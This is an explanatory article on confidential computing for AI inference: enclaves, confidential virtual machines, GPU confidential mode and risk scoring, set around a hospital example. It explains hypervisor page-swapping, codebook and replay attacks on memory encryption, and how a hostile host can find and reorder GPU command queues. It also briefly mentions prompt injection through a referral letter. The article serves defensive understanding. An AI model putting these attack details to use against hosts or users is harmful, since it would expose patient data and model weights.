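# Security Built into AI Hardware: Enclaves, Confidential Computing and Runtime Risk Scoring

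## What the hardware must protect, and from whom

Confidential computing protects data while a computer is processing it. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes the technique, defines it in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) as computation "in a hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer whose memory and code the hardware shields from all other software on the machine, including the operating system. "Attested" means that the chip can sign a report of which code the TEE holds, so that someone can check it remotely. According to Attoresi's *confidential computing*, a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, Arm introduced an early form for smartphones in 2004, followed by Intel in 2015 and AMD in 2017. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and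 Haddadi, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders in which 18% of organisations already ran confidential computing in production and another 57% were piloting or testing it.

AI services use confidential computing to protect the privacy of what people send to a model and of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Separate tools assign risk scores to machines, programs or single requests while the model runs.

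Suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarise patient notes. The developer that trained the model owns its weights but has no data centre, so it runs the model on servers rented from a cloud company. Every note therefore leaves the hospital, passes through the developer's software on the cloud company's servers, and comes back as a summary.

### Three parties, six adversaries

The hospital wants its notes and the summaries hidden from the cloud company and the developer. The developer wants its model's weights and design hidden from the cloud company and the hospital. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, says the cloud company wants to host the service while assuring the other two that it cannot read their material. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential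 AI Factories* adds that the cloud company needs protection too, because a customer's program may be malicious and try to break out into the machine that hosts it. *Tyche* (Ghosn, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a research system built around the same arrangement of user, model owner and cloud provider, assumes "full mutual distrust" among them.

The table lists the people and programs that might read memory in the hospital's case. The term "hypervisor" in the table means the software that runs several virtual machines on one physical machine, with each virtual machine behaving like a separate computer.

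| Adversary | What the adversary controls | What the adversary could take |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud administrator | Administrator rights on the server, its storage and its management tools | Notes, summaries, weights and keys in memory |
| Attacker with a compromised hypervisor | The layer beneath every virtual machine | The same, with the power to alter memory as well as read it |
| Another tenant (customer) of the cloud | A virtual machine on the same server | Fragments inferred from timing, or left over in shared memory |
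| Technician with physical access | The machine itself, its ports and memory modules | Memory contents read off the modules or the wiring |
| The developer's own staff | The code that handles the notes | Notes and summaries that this code copies or logs |
| Outside user | Nothing but the requests they send | Weights pieced together from answers; other people's data, drawn out by crafted requests |

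Hardware isolation works better against some of the six than others. It is meant mainly to protect against the administrator and the hypervisor, which control the infrastructure. Forough and colleagues say it partly protects against another tenant, who can no longer read memory directly but can still learn something from timing and from contention for shared parts of the chip.

The technician is a harder case, because vendors and researchers differ on which physical attacks the hardware should withstand. The Confidential Computing Consortium includes "basic" physical attacks, such as pulling out memory modules, monitoring the wiring between chips or plugging a hostile device into a port. It excludes attacks that need long or invasive access, such as scraping a chip open. Ghosn and colleagues exclude all physical attacks from the scope of their current system. RAND's short guide, *Confidential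 Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, repeats one company's description of hardware enclaves as tamper-proof against physical access, a stronger promise than the industry consortium makes.

The developer's staff pose a different problem, because a TEE keeps outsiders out and the developer's code runs inside it. Ghosn and colleagues call this a "binary trust model", in which the hardware protects whatever runs in the TEE from everything else but does not protect the contents from one another. The hospital has to hand its notes to software that could log them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that a hospital that cannot check what this software does with its data must simply trust the developer. Staff can be a danger to the developer too. For models with dangerous capabilities, the same paper suggests that a developer may want to keep the weights out of its own employees' reach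 from the start of training.

The outside user can attack without access to the server. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) models the client as a party that follows the rules but tries to work out the weights from the messages it legitimately receives. Memory isolation does not prevent this, because the service has to send answers to the client. It also does not stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. If a referral letter contains such an instruction and the model follows it, the TEE still executes the result.

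The table omits the chip maker because Attoresi identifies the hardware manufacturer as the original source of trust. The hospital, developer and cloud company all depend on this firm, and none of them controls it. The table also omits loss of service. The cloud company can always switch the server off, since TEEs protect secrecy and integrity but do not guarantee service. The Confidential Computing Consortium disclaims "absolute security". It says it aims to make spying by the machine's operator cost more than it is worth, which leaves open how much a well-funded state would be willing to spend.

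### Why encryption stops short

Data at rest is data in storage, such as the hospital's archive on a disk. Data in transit is data crossing a network. Encryption protects both well. A thief who removes the disk or taps the line between the hospital and the data centre gets only scrambled text.

Data in use is data that a processor is working on, and ordinary encryption does not protect it. A language model summarizing a note converts it into numbers and multiplies them by its weights, layer after layer. The multiplication needs the actual values, so the software must first decrypt both the note and the weights. While the model works, the note, the partial summary, the weights and often the keys are readable in memory. On a normal server, anyone who controls the operating system can copy them. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (2022), from the US standards agency NIST, names other workloads on the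 same hardware and compromised cloud administrators as likely sources of attack.

Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and secure multi-party computation splits a calculation among several machines so that none of them holds the whole input. Forough and colleagues put the slowdown at 100 to 10,000 times, so a summary that now takes two seconds would take between about three minutes and five and a half hours. Designers of AI services therefore turned to hardware that lets the processor work on unencrypted values and is designed to block all other access to them.

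Running the model on its own machines would solve only part of the hospital's problem. *DICOMPUTE* (2026) separates several properties that are often grouped under "privacy", including keeping data within a country, keeping control of the operator, the keys and the access rules, and preventing the people who run the machine from reading the data during computation. Local hosting does not provide the last of these, because the hospital's own administrators could still read every note. It also leaves the developer's weights exposed, since they now sit on a machine that the hospital controls. NVIDIA observes that, for this reason, organisations that must keep their data on their own premises often have to build their own models or use open-source ones.

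For developers, the weights are the larger worry. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 people from industry, government and civil society to rank the field's needs, and confidential computing came fourth in importance. They apply the argument above to weights: a model must be decrypted to run, and perimeter defences do not protect it at that point. The ranking deserves some caution as independent support because Irregular, which helped design the study, is Pattern Labs under a new name and, as the study discloses, sells security assessments of the kind the study recommends.

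### The parts of the server

The server in the example has several processors. The central processing unit (CPU) runs the operating system and general software. The graphics processing unit (GPU) does the model's multiplications, thousands at a time, and has its own memory, so protecting only the CPU would leave the notes exposed for most of the work. The data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processors and memory, and it can run security software separately from the rest of the machine. Everything outside the TEE, including the operating system, the hypervisor and the administrators, is called the host, and confidential computing treats all of it as untrusted.

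The checks use hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file or program, and changing the file or program changes the fingerprint. Engineers call a hash a measurement when the machine records it while loading code or settings. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can verify. A chip can produce evidence about the code in a TEE by hashing the code and signing the result. In the talk *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, Bursell, the consortium's executive director, explains that the signing key traces back to the chip's manufacturer.

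Every series of checks needs a starting point that nothing else checks, called the root of trust. It is usually a key and a piece of start-up code fixed in silicon. Each piece of code then measures the next before handing over control, up to the operating system and beyond. NIST advises keeping the root as small as possible, and notes that fixing it in hardware makes it hard for an attacker to change but may leave the manufacturer unable to repair it.

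The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly and honestly for the protection to hold. On an ordinary cloud server, the hospital's trusted computing base would include the processors and their firmware (the low-level software that controls a device), the hypervisor, the host's operating system, everyone with administrator rights, and the developer's program. A TEE removes the hypervisor, the host's operating system and the administrators, leaving the processors, their firmware and the program inside the TEE.

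### Built in or added on

The term "built-in security" is most useful when it covers only controls that still work when the operating system above them is compromised. Controls that the operating system can switch off are added layers. Vendors use the term more broadly.

Hardware security matters because each layer of a computer depends on the ones beneath it. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a programmer could write a module for the operating system's core that stops one program from reading another's memory, but an attacker able to load a second module could disable the first. Firmware sits below the operating system, but it can be compromised too. NIST cites LoJax, malware discovered in 2018 that infected a computer's start-up firmware, survived reinstallation of the operating system and evaded standard virus scans.

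An output filter on the hospital's rented server could read each summary before it goes out and block any that names the wrong patient. If the filter runs as ordinary software on the host, an administrator can stop it, edit its rules or replace it. More simply, the administrator can copy the summary from memory before the filter runs. The filter is therefore only an added layer of protection, however good its rules are. Forough and colleagues conclude the same about output classifiers and prompt guards in general, since anyone with enough privilege at a lower level of the system can bypass them.

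The same filter passes the test if it runs inside the TEE and is included in the measured code. The host can still refuse to deliver the summary, but it can no longer read the text or rewrite the rules. The move does not make the filter more accurate, and it will still miss any name it missed on the host. "Built in" describes what a control depends on, not how well it works. The added version, running on the host, is still useful against an outside user who has no rights on the server and so cannot switch it off. Against that user, a filter may do more than memory isolation can.

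A monitor on a DPU is protected in a different way, by running outside the host. NVIDIA's *Networking DOCA SDK Documentation* describes one, DOCA Argus, that has its own "trust domain", and NVIDIA says elsewhere that it operates independently of the computer it protects. An attacker who takes over the host's operating system does not automatically gain control of the DPU. That attacker can still tamper with the memory the monitor inspects, however, so its reports may not be accurate.

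### What a risk score is a score of

"Real-time model risk scoring" has no standard definition. The words could describe a number or grade attached to any of three different objects:

- **The platform.** The score expresses how far the machine's hardware, firmware and settings match a known good state, which NIST calls platform trust.
- **The workload.** The score expresses whether a running program is behaving as expected, judged for instance by what a monitor on a DPU finds in memory.
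- **The request.** The score expresses how likely it is that one prompt, or the answer to it, is harmful or discloses something it should not.

A good score for one object implies little about the others. The hospital's server could be working properly and the developer's program running as written while an outside user prompts the model to reveal another patient's history.

The scores also differ in what data they require. A platform score requires only hashes and settings, not patient text. NVIDIA makes a similar claim about Argus, saying that it extracts information only from the operating system's internal records. Judging the content of a request requires reading the patient's note, so either the scoring program runs inside the TEE beside the model, or the hospital lets something outside the TEE read text that the TEE is meant to hide.

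## How a processor hides memory from its own operator

A cloud company that cannot read the hospital's notes still has to run the server that holds them. Its hypervisor decides which programs run, when, and with how much memory. On a processor with a TEE, the host still assigns memory, but the hardware records who owns each piece and checks that record when software tries to use the piece.

Computers divide memory into pages, usually 4 kilobytes each. A program uses virtual addresses, and the processor finds the matching physical addresses in page tables that the operating system maintains. On a server with virtual machines, the guest operating system inside each virtual machine maintains one set of tables and the hypervisor maintains another. Whoever controls a table decides which physical page an address maps to, so a hostile host could use its tables to access a program's data or replace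 it.

### Enclaves

An enclave is a trusted execution environment (TEE) that holds one program or part of one. The best-known version is Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX). Costan and Devadas's *Intel SGX Explained* describes how the host builds an enclave without gaining access to it. The machine reserves a region of memory at start-up. The operating system picks pages from that region and instructs the processor to copy the program into them. The processor hashes the contents as it loads them. Once it marks the enclave as initialised, the operating system can no longer add pages this way. The host can see everything it loads, so the program must start without secrets and receive them later over an encrypted connection.

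The processor also keeps a table that software cannot read, with one entry per page. According to Intel's developer's manual (2016), each entry includes the enclave that owns the page, the virtual address at which the page must appear, and the permissions to read, write or execute it. When enclave code uses an address, the processor translates it with the operating system's tables and then checks the result against the entry. If the operating system has swapped two of the enclave's pages, the addresses no longer match and the processor raises a fault. Processors cache recent translations for speed. *SecScale* (2024), a research design for larger enclaves, describes a circuit that checks each translation before it enters the cache.

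An operating system or hypervisor that reads an enclave page gets a useless value. According to Intel's manual, this could be all ones or encrypted data, for example, and the processor may ignore writes from outside the enclave. Interrupts could also leak data, because the operating system normally takes over the processor while the program's working values are still in the registers. SGX first saves those values inside the enclave and replaces them with dummy values.

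### Confidential virtual machines

A confidential virtual machine is a TEE that holds a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. AMD's current version is SEV-SNP. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* why earlier versions, which only encrypted the guest's memory and later its registers, were not enough. The hypervisor could not read the guest's data, but it could still point an address at the wrong page, restore an old encrypted copy, map two addresses to one page or overwrite a page with junk.

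SEV-SNP adds a reverse map table with a 16-byte entry for every physical page. Each entry records which virtual machine owns the page, the guest address where it must appear, and whether the guest has accepted it. The hypervisor assigns a page with an instruction that always clears the "accepted" mark, and only the guest can set the mark again.

Suppose the guest has stored a patient's note at address A, which leads to physical page X. A hostile hypervisor can try to make the guest read something else by assigning page Y to the same guest at the same address, then changing its own page tables so that A leads to Y. When the guest next reads A, the hardware finds the right owner and address in Y's entry but no "accepted" mark, so it raises an exception. Because the guest had already accepted a page at A, the exception shows that the hypervisor has switched pages, and the guest should shut down.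 If the guest accepted Y instead, the hypervisor could then alternate between X and Y without detection.

The hardware checks the table when the hypervisor writes to a guest's page, and *Enabling Extended SGX Enclaves inside Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) confirms that only a page's owner can write to it. AMD processors skip the check when the hypervisor reads a page, because the hypervisor gets only ciphertext. Newer AMD processors can also withhold the ciphertext, a feature called ciphertext hiding, and a guest can refuse to start without it.

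Intel's design, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), relies more on software. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) describes the TDX Module, a program signed by Intel that runs in a processor mode closed to the hypervisor. The hypervisor still chooses which pages to give a virtual machine. The module then moves them into protected memory, makes sure each belongs to at most one virtual machine, and maintains the page tables for private memory. The virtual machine must accept the pages before using them.

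TDX also stores an owner bit for every 64 bytes of memory. When the hypervisor reads protected memory, the memory controller checks the bit and returns zeros. The hypervisor can write to protected memory, but doing so clears the bit. The guest's next read of that location fails, and the TDX module permanently shuts down the virtual machine.

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) runs protected virtual machines called realms. According to Arm's *Protecting AI with Confidential Computing*, the host hypervisor decides which realm runs and how much memory it gets, and a program called the Realm Management Monitor carries out those decisions. The processor divides all memory into four "worlds": normal, secure, realm and root. A monitor in the root world keeps the table that assigns each page to a world. According to Linaro, which develops software for Arm chips, the hardware checks this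 table on every access to physical memory. The hypervisor can add a realm's page to its own page tables, but trying to access the page through that entry causes a fault before any data leaves the memory system.

CCA is the least mature of these designs. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) tested a CCA tool on an emulator because no production hardware was available. However, heise's *Azure Cobalt 200* reports that Microsoft built CCA functions into its latest Arm server processor, and Microsoft (2026) has opened an early preview of virtual machines on that processor.

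### Encryption between the processor and its memory

Ownership checks stop software on the server but not a technician who pulls out a memory module, so the processor also encrypts the data it sends to memory. Data stays readable inside the processor chip, including its caches, and an engine in the memory controller encrypts it on the way out.

In SEV-SNP, a small security processor on the same chip generates a random key for each virtual machine and loads it into the memory controller. Every memory request carries a number identifying the virtual machine, which the controller uses to select the key. The hypervisor sets this number but has no access to the key. TDX also gives each virtual machine its own key, while SGX uses a single key for all enclaves. Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2021) explain in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* that SGX separates enclaves by access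 checks alone and uses encryption only to protect data outside the chip.

Current server TEEs encrypt memory with the standard cipher AES in a mode called XTS or its close relative XEX. The engine handles 16 bytes at a time:

C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

P is the original data, C is the ciphertext, E is AES encryption under the secret key, and ⊕ combines two strings of bits by setting each result bit to 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. The engine computes T, the "tweak", from the physical address. The tweak makes the same data produce different ciphertext at different addresses, which prevents an attacker from usefully copying an encrypted block elsewhere. But nothing in the formula changes over time, so writing the same data to the same address under the same key always produces the same ciphertext.

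In a toy version with single digits, addition that keeps only the last digit replaces ⊕, and the secret cipher turns 3 into 0, 4 into 6 and 7 into 1. A program records test results as 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The tweak is 3 at address A and 6 at address B. To write a positive result at A, the engine computes 1 + 3 = 4, turns 4 into 6, and adds 3 again to get 9.

| Write | Address | Result | Calculation | Ciphertext |
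|---|---|---|---|---|
| First patient | A | 1 | 1 + 3 = 4 → 6; 6 + 3 = 9 | 9 |
| Second patient | A | 0 | 0 + 3 = 3 → 0; 0 + 3 = 3 | 3 |
| Third patient | A | 1 | 1 + 3 = 4 → 6; 6 + 3 = 9 | 9 |
| Fourth patient | B | 1 | 1 + 6 = 7 → 1; 1 + 6 = 7 | 7 |

An observer who sees 9, 3, 9 at address A learns that the first and third patients had the same result. If the observer also knows that the first was positive, they can work out the other two without the key. Comparing the 7 at address B with the values at A reveals nothing.

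In a technical paper on memory protection, Intel (2026) describes the same weakness, calling the method a "codebook" from which an attacker can build a separate dictionary for each 16-byte block. A real block has far more possible values than a digit, so the blocks at risk are those that take only a few values, such as a yes-or-no field padded with zeros. Programmers can mix in fresh random data at every write, but this takes extra storage. Adding random data only once makes the dictionary larger but doesn't eliminate it.

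The attacker has to see the ciphertext repeatedly. Ciphertext hiding on AMD and the fixed values returned by TDX prevent the hypervisor from seeing it, but an interposer, a device placed between the processor and its memory modules, still can. Intel says this encryption does not protect against attacks that use such a device to replay data.

### What server chips gave up for speed and size

The original SGX, made for personal computers, did not have this weakness. Sakurai notes that SGX's tweak changed with every write, so the same data looked different each time. Its encryption engine also kept a tree of counters and check values over the protected memory, with the top of the tree stored inside the processor. If someone altered the memory or restored an old copy, the values no longer matched.

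The tree limited how much memory SGX could protect. *SecScale* gives the size of the protected region as 128 to 256 megabytes. When a program needed more, SGX had to encrypt pages and move them to ordinary memory. *A Comprehensive Benchmark Suite for Intel SGX* (2022) measured this at about 12,000 processor cycles per page. A language model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each occupies 14 gigabytes, and it typically reads all of them for each word or part of a word it writes. Moving that many pages would take a 3-gigahertz processor core about 14 seconds each time, before the model did any arithmetic.

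Johnson and colleagues at Intel explain that each level added to the tree multiplied the protected memory by eight, but the processor then had to fetch more of the tree from memory for each access, and the tree itself took up memory. Intel therefore dropped the tree from server chips instead of enlarging it, and switched to AES-XTS, whose only overhead is a small delay on each memory operation. Intel puts the new limit at 512 gigabytes per processor, up from 256 megabytes.

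In exchange, Intel gave up most of the protection against people with physical access. The table combines the comparison by Johnson and colleagues with Intel's 2026 figures. "Integrity mode" is an optional setting on some newer chips that stores a short check value with every 64 bytes.

| Threat | Original SGX | Server chips | Server chips in integrity mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software reads, alters or replays memory | Protected | Protected | Protected |
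| Physical attacker reads memory | Protected | Only if the attacker sees each ciphertext once | Only if the attacker sees each ciphertext once |
| Physical attacker alters memory | Protected | Not protected | Partly protected |
| Physical attacker replays old memory | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |

In a replay attack, the attacker puts an old ciphertext back at its original address, where it decrypts correctly. If a patient withdraws consent and the program changes a stored "yes" to "no", an attacker who controls the memory modules could restore the "yes". Integrity mode does not catch this because it computes the check value from the ciphertext, the tweak, the owner bit and a secret key, none of which records when the write took place. An old ciphertext therefore still passes the check if its old check value is restored with it. The mode also takes up space otherwise used for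 error correction.

The tree had also caught changes that software made through an alias, a second address that leads to the same physical memory and so bypasses the ownership check. To close the gap left by dropping the tree, Intel's server chips mark each line of enclave memory with a spare bit, and trusted firmware searches for aliases at start-up.

AMD's design makes a similar compromise. Asad and colleagues observe that the company operating the hypervisor is usually also the one that houses the machine. SEV-SNP is designed to protect against the software this company runs, but it relies on the company not to tamper with the running hardware. That may be reasonable if the hospital mainly fears a hacked hypervisor or a curious administrator working remotely. The design is much weaker against a cloud company that is dishonest or that a government compels to cooperate.

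### Less trusted code or less rewriting

The designs also differ in how much software the hospital must trust and how much the developer must change.

| Design | What the host gets when it reads a protected page | Software that must be trusted | Moving an existing program |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX | A useless value, such as all ones or ciphertext | Intel's microcode and signing enclaves; the enclave's own code | Split the program, or run all of it on a compatibility layer |
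| AMD SEV-SNP | Ciphertext, or no ciphertext if hiding is on | AMD's microcode and security firmware; everything in the virtual machine | Mostly unchanged, on an adapted operating system |
| Intel TDX | A fixed value, such as zeros | Intel's microcode, TDX Module, loaders and signing enclave; everything in the virtual machine | Mostly unchanged, on an adapted operating system |
| Arm CCA | A fault | The realm and root monitors; everything in the virtual machine | Mostly unchanged, on an adapted operating system |

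SGX can have the smallest trusted computing base. In an example from Costan and Devadas, a medical image service puts only decryption, image processing and re-encryption inside the enclave. The code that receives and stores the encrypted files stays outside. To split an existing program this way, a developer has to decide which parts belong in the enclave and rewrite the code accordingly. Cheng and colleagues mention tools, such as SCONE and Graphene, that run unmodified programs in enclaves, but putting a whole program inside loses much of the size advantage.

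A developer can move a whole service into a confidential virtual machine with few changes, though the guest operating system does need some. Network cards and disks normally cannot reach private memory, so the guest has to encrypt data and then copy it through shared pages that the host can read. Under TDX, Linux also restricts the guest to a few drivers hardened against malicious input from the host.

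The drawback is that a flaw anywhere in the guest operating system can expose the notes. The vendor's own code grows too. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026), a review by Google in collaboration with Intel, counted 34,862 more lines of code in version 1.5 of the TDX Module than in version 1.0. The new features include moving a running virtual machine to another server, which cloud companies want for maintenance but the hospital may never need.

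SEV-SNP offers a partial remedy by dividing a virtual machine into four privilege levels with separate permissions for each page. A developer could keep keys at the most privileged level, where the guest's main operating system can't reach them. A confidential virtual machine is still the more practical choice for a language model, which depends on many libraries and drivers.

### Technologies that are easy to confuse with a TEE

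Secure boot checks the signature on each piece of start-up code before running it. *KingsGuard* (Allaqband, Deepanjali S and colleagues, 2026) relies on it to make sure that the software managing its enclaves is genuine. Secure boot doesn't stop an administrator from reading the memory of a machine that booted correctly.

A trusted platform module (TPM) is a security component, often a separate chip, that stores measurements of a computer's software and signs them for a remote party. Costan and Devadas point out that the original TPM design covered all the software on the computer, so a hospital using it would have to trust the cloud company's entire system. The TPM also does not hide one program's memory from the other software on the computer.

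A hardware security module is a dedicated device that stores keys and uses them to sign or decrypt without releasing them. It protects keys well but is not built to run a language model, so a hospital could keep its master key in one and still need a TEE for the notes.

Homomorphic encryption and secure multi-party computation protect data during computation without relying on a chip maker to build an isolated area. Homomorphic encryption relies on mathematics, and multi-party computation also assumes that the machines sharing the work do not all collude. Both methods slow computation by a factor of 100 to 10,000, which Forough and colleagues consider too slow for interactive use of models with billions of weights.

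### The host can still stop the machine

No TEE design can guarantee service, because the hypervisor still allocates processor time and memory. The host can starve a confidential virtual machine of either, or never start it.

The integrity checks give the host another way to stop the service. A single stray write from the hypervisor to a TDX guest's private memory leads to the guest's shutdown, and an SEV-SNP guest that detects a switched page is supposed to stop itself. Both designs respond to tampering by stopping the guest because it would otherwise continue with corrupted data. If the hospital depends on its summaries, it needs a second provider or a way to work without them.

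## How the protection is extended to GPUs, and what it costs

A confidential virtual machine protects the hospital's notes only inside the server's main processor and its memory. The GPU, which does most of a large model's computation, connects to the processor over PCIe, the standard link for add-on devices. The processor's ownership checks and memory encryption do not extend across that link.

The virtual machine can encrypt everything it sends to a disk or network card, but a GPU has to compute with the notes and the weights, so they must be readable in its memory. On an ordinary server, the host can read that memory through address windows the GPU provides for management, and a technician can record the traffic on the link to the GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which researchers reconstructed neural networks by snooping on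 such traffic.

NVIDIA introduced GPU confidential mode with its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and kept it in Blackwell (including the B200 and B300). In this mode, the GPU disables most management interfaces and encrypts the traffic between itself and the confidential virtual machine. The mode requires Intel TDX or AMD SEV. The virtual machine holds the data before it reaches the GPU, as well as the encryption keys for the link, so an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine can read the data without attacking the GPU.

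### Four kinds of engine and 44 keys

Several small processors inside the GPU share the security work. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts early and checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware of the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU's resources. Another processor, SEC2, verifies signed commands and wipes memory. Copy engines move large amounts of data in and out of the GPU and have their own encryption hardware.

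NVIDIA publishes little about how these engines divide their tasks. According to its patents, SEC2 switches the GPU into confidential mode and produces the GPU's signed report, but NVIDIA engineers said in a talk that the FSP does both. Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for security because a customer has to trust both engines anyway.

At start-up, the GPU reserves a "compute protected region" of its memory, which a firewall stops the host from reading. The region can take up about 90% of the total memory, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the analysis. Once a program on the GPU has accessed the region, the hardware raises a fault if the program tries to use memory outside it. A faulty or malicious program therefore cannot simply write protected data somewhere the host can read. Copy engines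 can move data out, but they encrypt it first.

The GSP and the NVIDIA driver inside the virtual machine agree on a shared secret, from which they derive 44 keys. Most belong to the copy engines. An H100 has eight of these, and each uses separate keys for the two directions of travel and for two kinds of software, applications and drivers:

8 engines × 2 directions × 2 kinds of software = 32 keys

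The GSP and SEC2 each have six keys. The GSP's keys protect management commands, small memory transfers and error reports, and SEC2's keys protect the commands that launch work or wipe memory.

### One block of weights crosses the link

Suppose the developer's weights are in the virtual machine's private memory and the next block has to go to the GPU.

1. The driver for CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, encrypts the block with a copy engine's key for application data travelling to the GPU.
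2. The driver puts the encrypted block in a staging buffer, also called a bounce buffer, in the memory that the virtual machine shares with the host.
3. The copy engine fetches the block across PCIe.
4. The engine checks that nobody has altered the block, decrypts it and writes it to the protected region.
5. The GPU's arithmetic units read the weights and use them.

The results return by the same route in reverse, under a different key.

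Unlike the encryption of the server's main memory, the encryption on the GPU link stops a technician from replaying old data. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the link uses a cipher mode called AES-GCM with a number that changes for every message, so sending the same block twice produces different ciphertext. Both ends also keep count. If an attacker records a message and sends it again later, the receiver has already moved on to the next number and the check fails.

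Gu and colleagues had to infer part of this account because NVIDIA keeps the CUDA driver's code closed, so they could not follow a block of weights all the way. They saw the driver request the copy engines' keys and intercepted its calls to an encryption library, then worked out the rest from what the design requires. Copies in the other direction provide supporting evidence. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) copied 8.25 gibibytes from a GPU to a virtual machine and recorded 17,505 decryption calls. The calls averaged about 517 kilobytes, which matched the size of the staging buffer.

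Once the weights arrive, they stay unencrypted in the GPU's memory. Data-centre GPUs such as the H100 have their memory in the same package as the processor, and NVIDIA relies on the firewall to protect it. An attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections inside, which NVIDIA excludes from the attacks the mode is meant to withstand. The RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell GPU, has external memory chips, and NVIDIA says the GPU encrypts the traffic between itself and those chips.

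Before another customer can use the GPU, a reset deletes the session keys and wipes the memory.

### What the host can still see

Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, tested how well the mode hides this activity from a hostile host. Their server had two AMD processors with SEV-SNP and eight H100s, and they assigned one H100 to a confidential virtual machine. They added recording code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, replaced the encryption library with a version that logged its use, and examined the shared memory from the hypervisor.

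They first tried to read the GPU's control registers, the small storage locations that hold its settings and status. Their program stepped through the whole 16-megabyte address window four bytes at a time, making about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, 1,042 returned another value, and the rest returned errors.

The 99.78% figure overstates what the test shows about the firewall, because most of these addresses revealed nothing in normal mode either. Four-fifths returned errors in that mode, and only 7.94%, or about 333,000, returned non-zero values. The drop from 333,000 readable locations to 1,042 is a better measure of what the firewall hides. That drop is still large, but NVIDIA has not published what most of the registers do, so outsiders cannot tell whether leaving any of the 1,042 readable is dangerous.

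The team then examined the six routes by which data and commands travel between the virtual machine and the GPU.

| Route | What it carries | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Management commands to the GSP | Requests to configure and manage the GPU | Contents encrypted; queue positions, sequence numbers and lengths readable |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Small pieces of driver data | Contents encrypted; timing reveals whether a transfer is large or small |
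| Memory fault reports | Details of failed memory accesses | Contents encrypted; a counter shows when a new fault occurs |
| Unified memory | Pages that move automatically between processor and GPU | Most commands encrypted; some of SEC2's queue data and completion signals exposed |
| Memory wiping | Commands to erase freed memory | Commands signed but readable; completion signals unprotected |
| CUDA | Weights, notes, answers and the programs that process them | Unknown, because the code is closed |

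The management commands leak the most. The virtual machine and the GSP exchange them through queues in shared memory, which also holds a table of the queues' addresses. The first entry in the table is the table's own address, so a hostile host can find the table by scanning memory for a page that begins with its own address. The host can then observe each command and sometimes guess its type from its length. It can also change the markers that show which command comes next. Encryption prevents the host from forging commands, but Gu and colleagues warn that changing the markers could make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder them.

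The timing leak is narrower, because an observer could learn something about the size of a transfer but nothing directly about its content. The researchers timed 4,394 transfers through the GSP over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer.

SEC2 can decrypt and verify data but cannot encrypt it, so the signals it sends when it finishes a job are exposed. A host could tamper with the signal that memory wiping is complete. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the queue data and making commands take a constant amount of time. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

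None of these leaks exposed a note, an answer or a model's weights to the researchers, but they show that a cloud company could observe patterns in the GPU's activity and perhaps disrupt it. The more serious gap is in the last row of the table, because the hospital's notes and the developer's weights travel by the CUDA route, which the researchers could inspect least. The lack of findings there is therefore weak evidence that the route is safe. The researchers also tested only one GPU at a time, with drivers from the 550 and 570 series, so their results do not cover the multi-GPU features NVIDIA added.

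### Several GPUs in one protected system

Large models need more than one GPU. A model with 397 billion weights occupies 397 gigabytes at one byte per weight, and a B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory. The GPUs split the model and constantly exchange partial results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs. These results are computed from the patient's note, so the link needs protection too.

Hopper protects traffic between GPUs mainly by keeping other customers off the machine. A mode called Protected PCIe assigns eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them to a single confidential virtual machine. The system encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs but leaves NVLink unencrypted for speed, so someone who can tap NVLink or its switches might read or alter the data. The arrangement is also wasteful, since a customer who needs two GPUs has to take all eight.

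Blackwell encrypts NVLink and can put up to eight GPUs in one confidential virtual machine. It can also divide a server among customers. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested this on a server with eight B300s, whose switches allow groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. They ran two confidential virtual machines at once with two GPUs each, and each machine could detect only its own pair. Data moved between the GPUs in a pair at 510 gigabytes per second.

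Sharing the switches makes the hospital depend on Fabric Manager, a program the host runs to set the routes that NVLink traffic can take. The hospital can check its virtual machine and its GPUs, but Yin and Wang point out that it cannot verify Fabric Manager itself, its configuration or the routes it has set. A customer using a single GPU without NVLink does not have this dependency.

VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's next-generation rack system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. That would let a much larger model run inside one protected system. The customer would also have to trust many more components, and outside researchers would need to examine them as Gu and colleagues examined the H100.

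### Replacing the staging buffer

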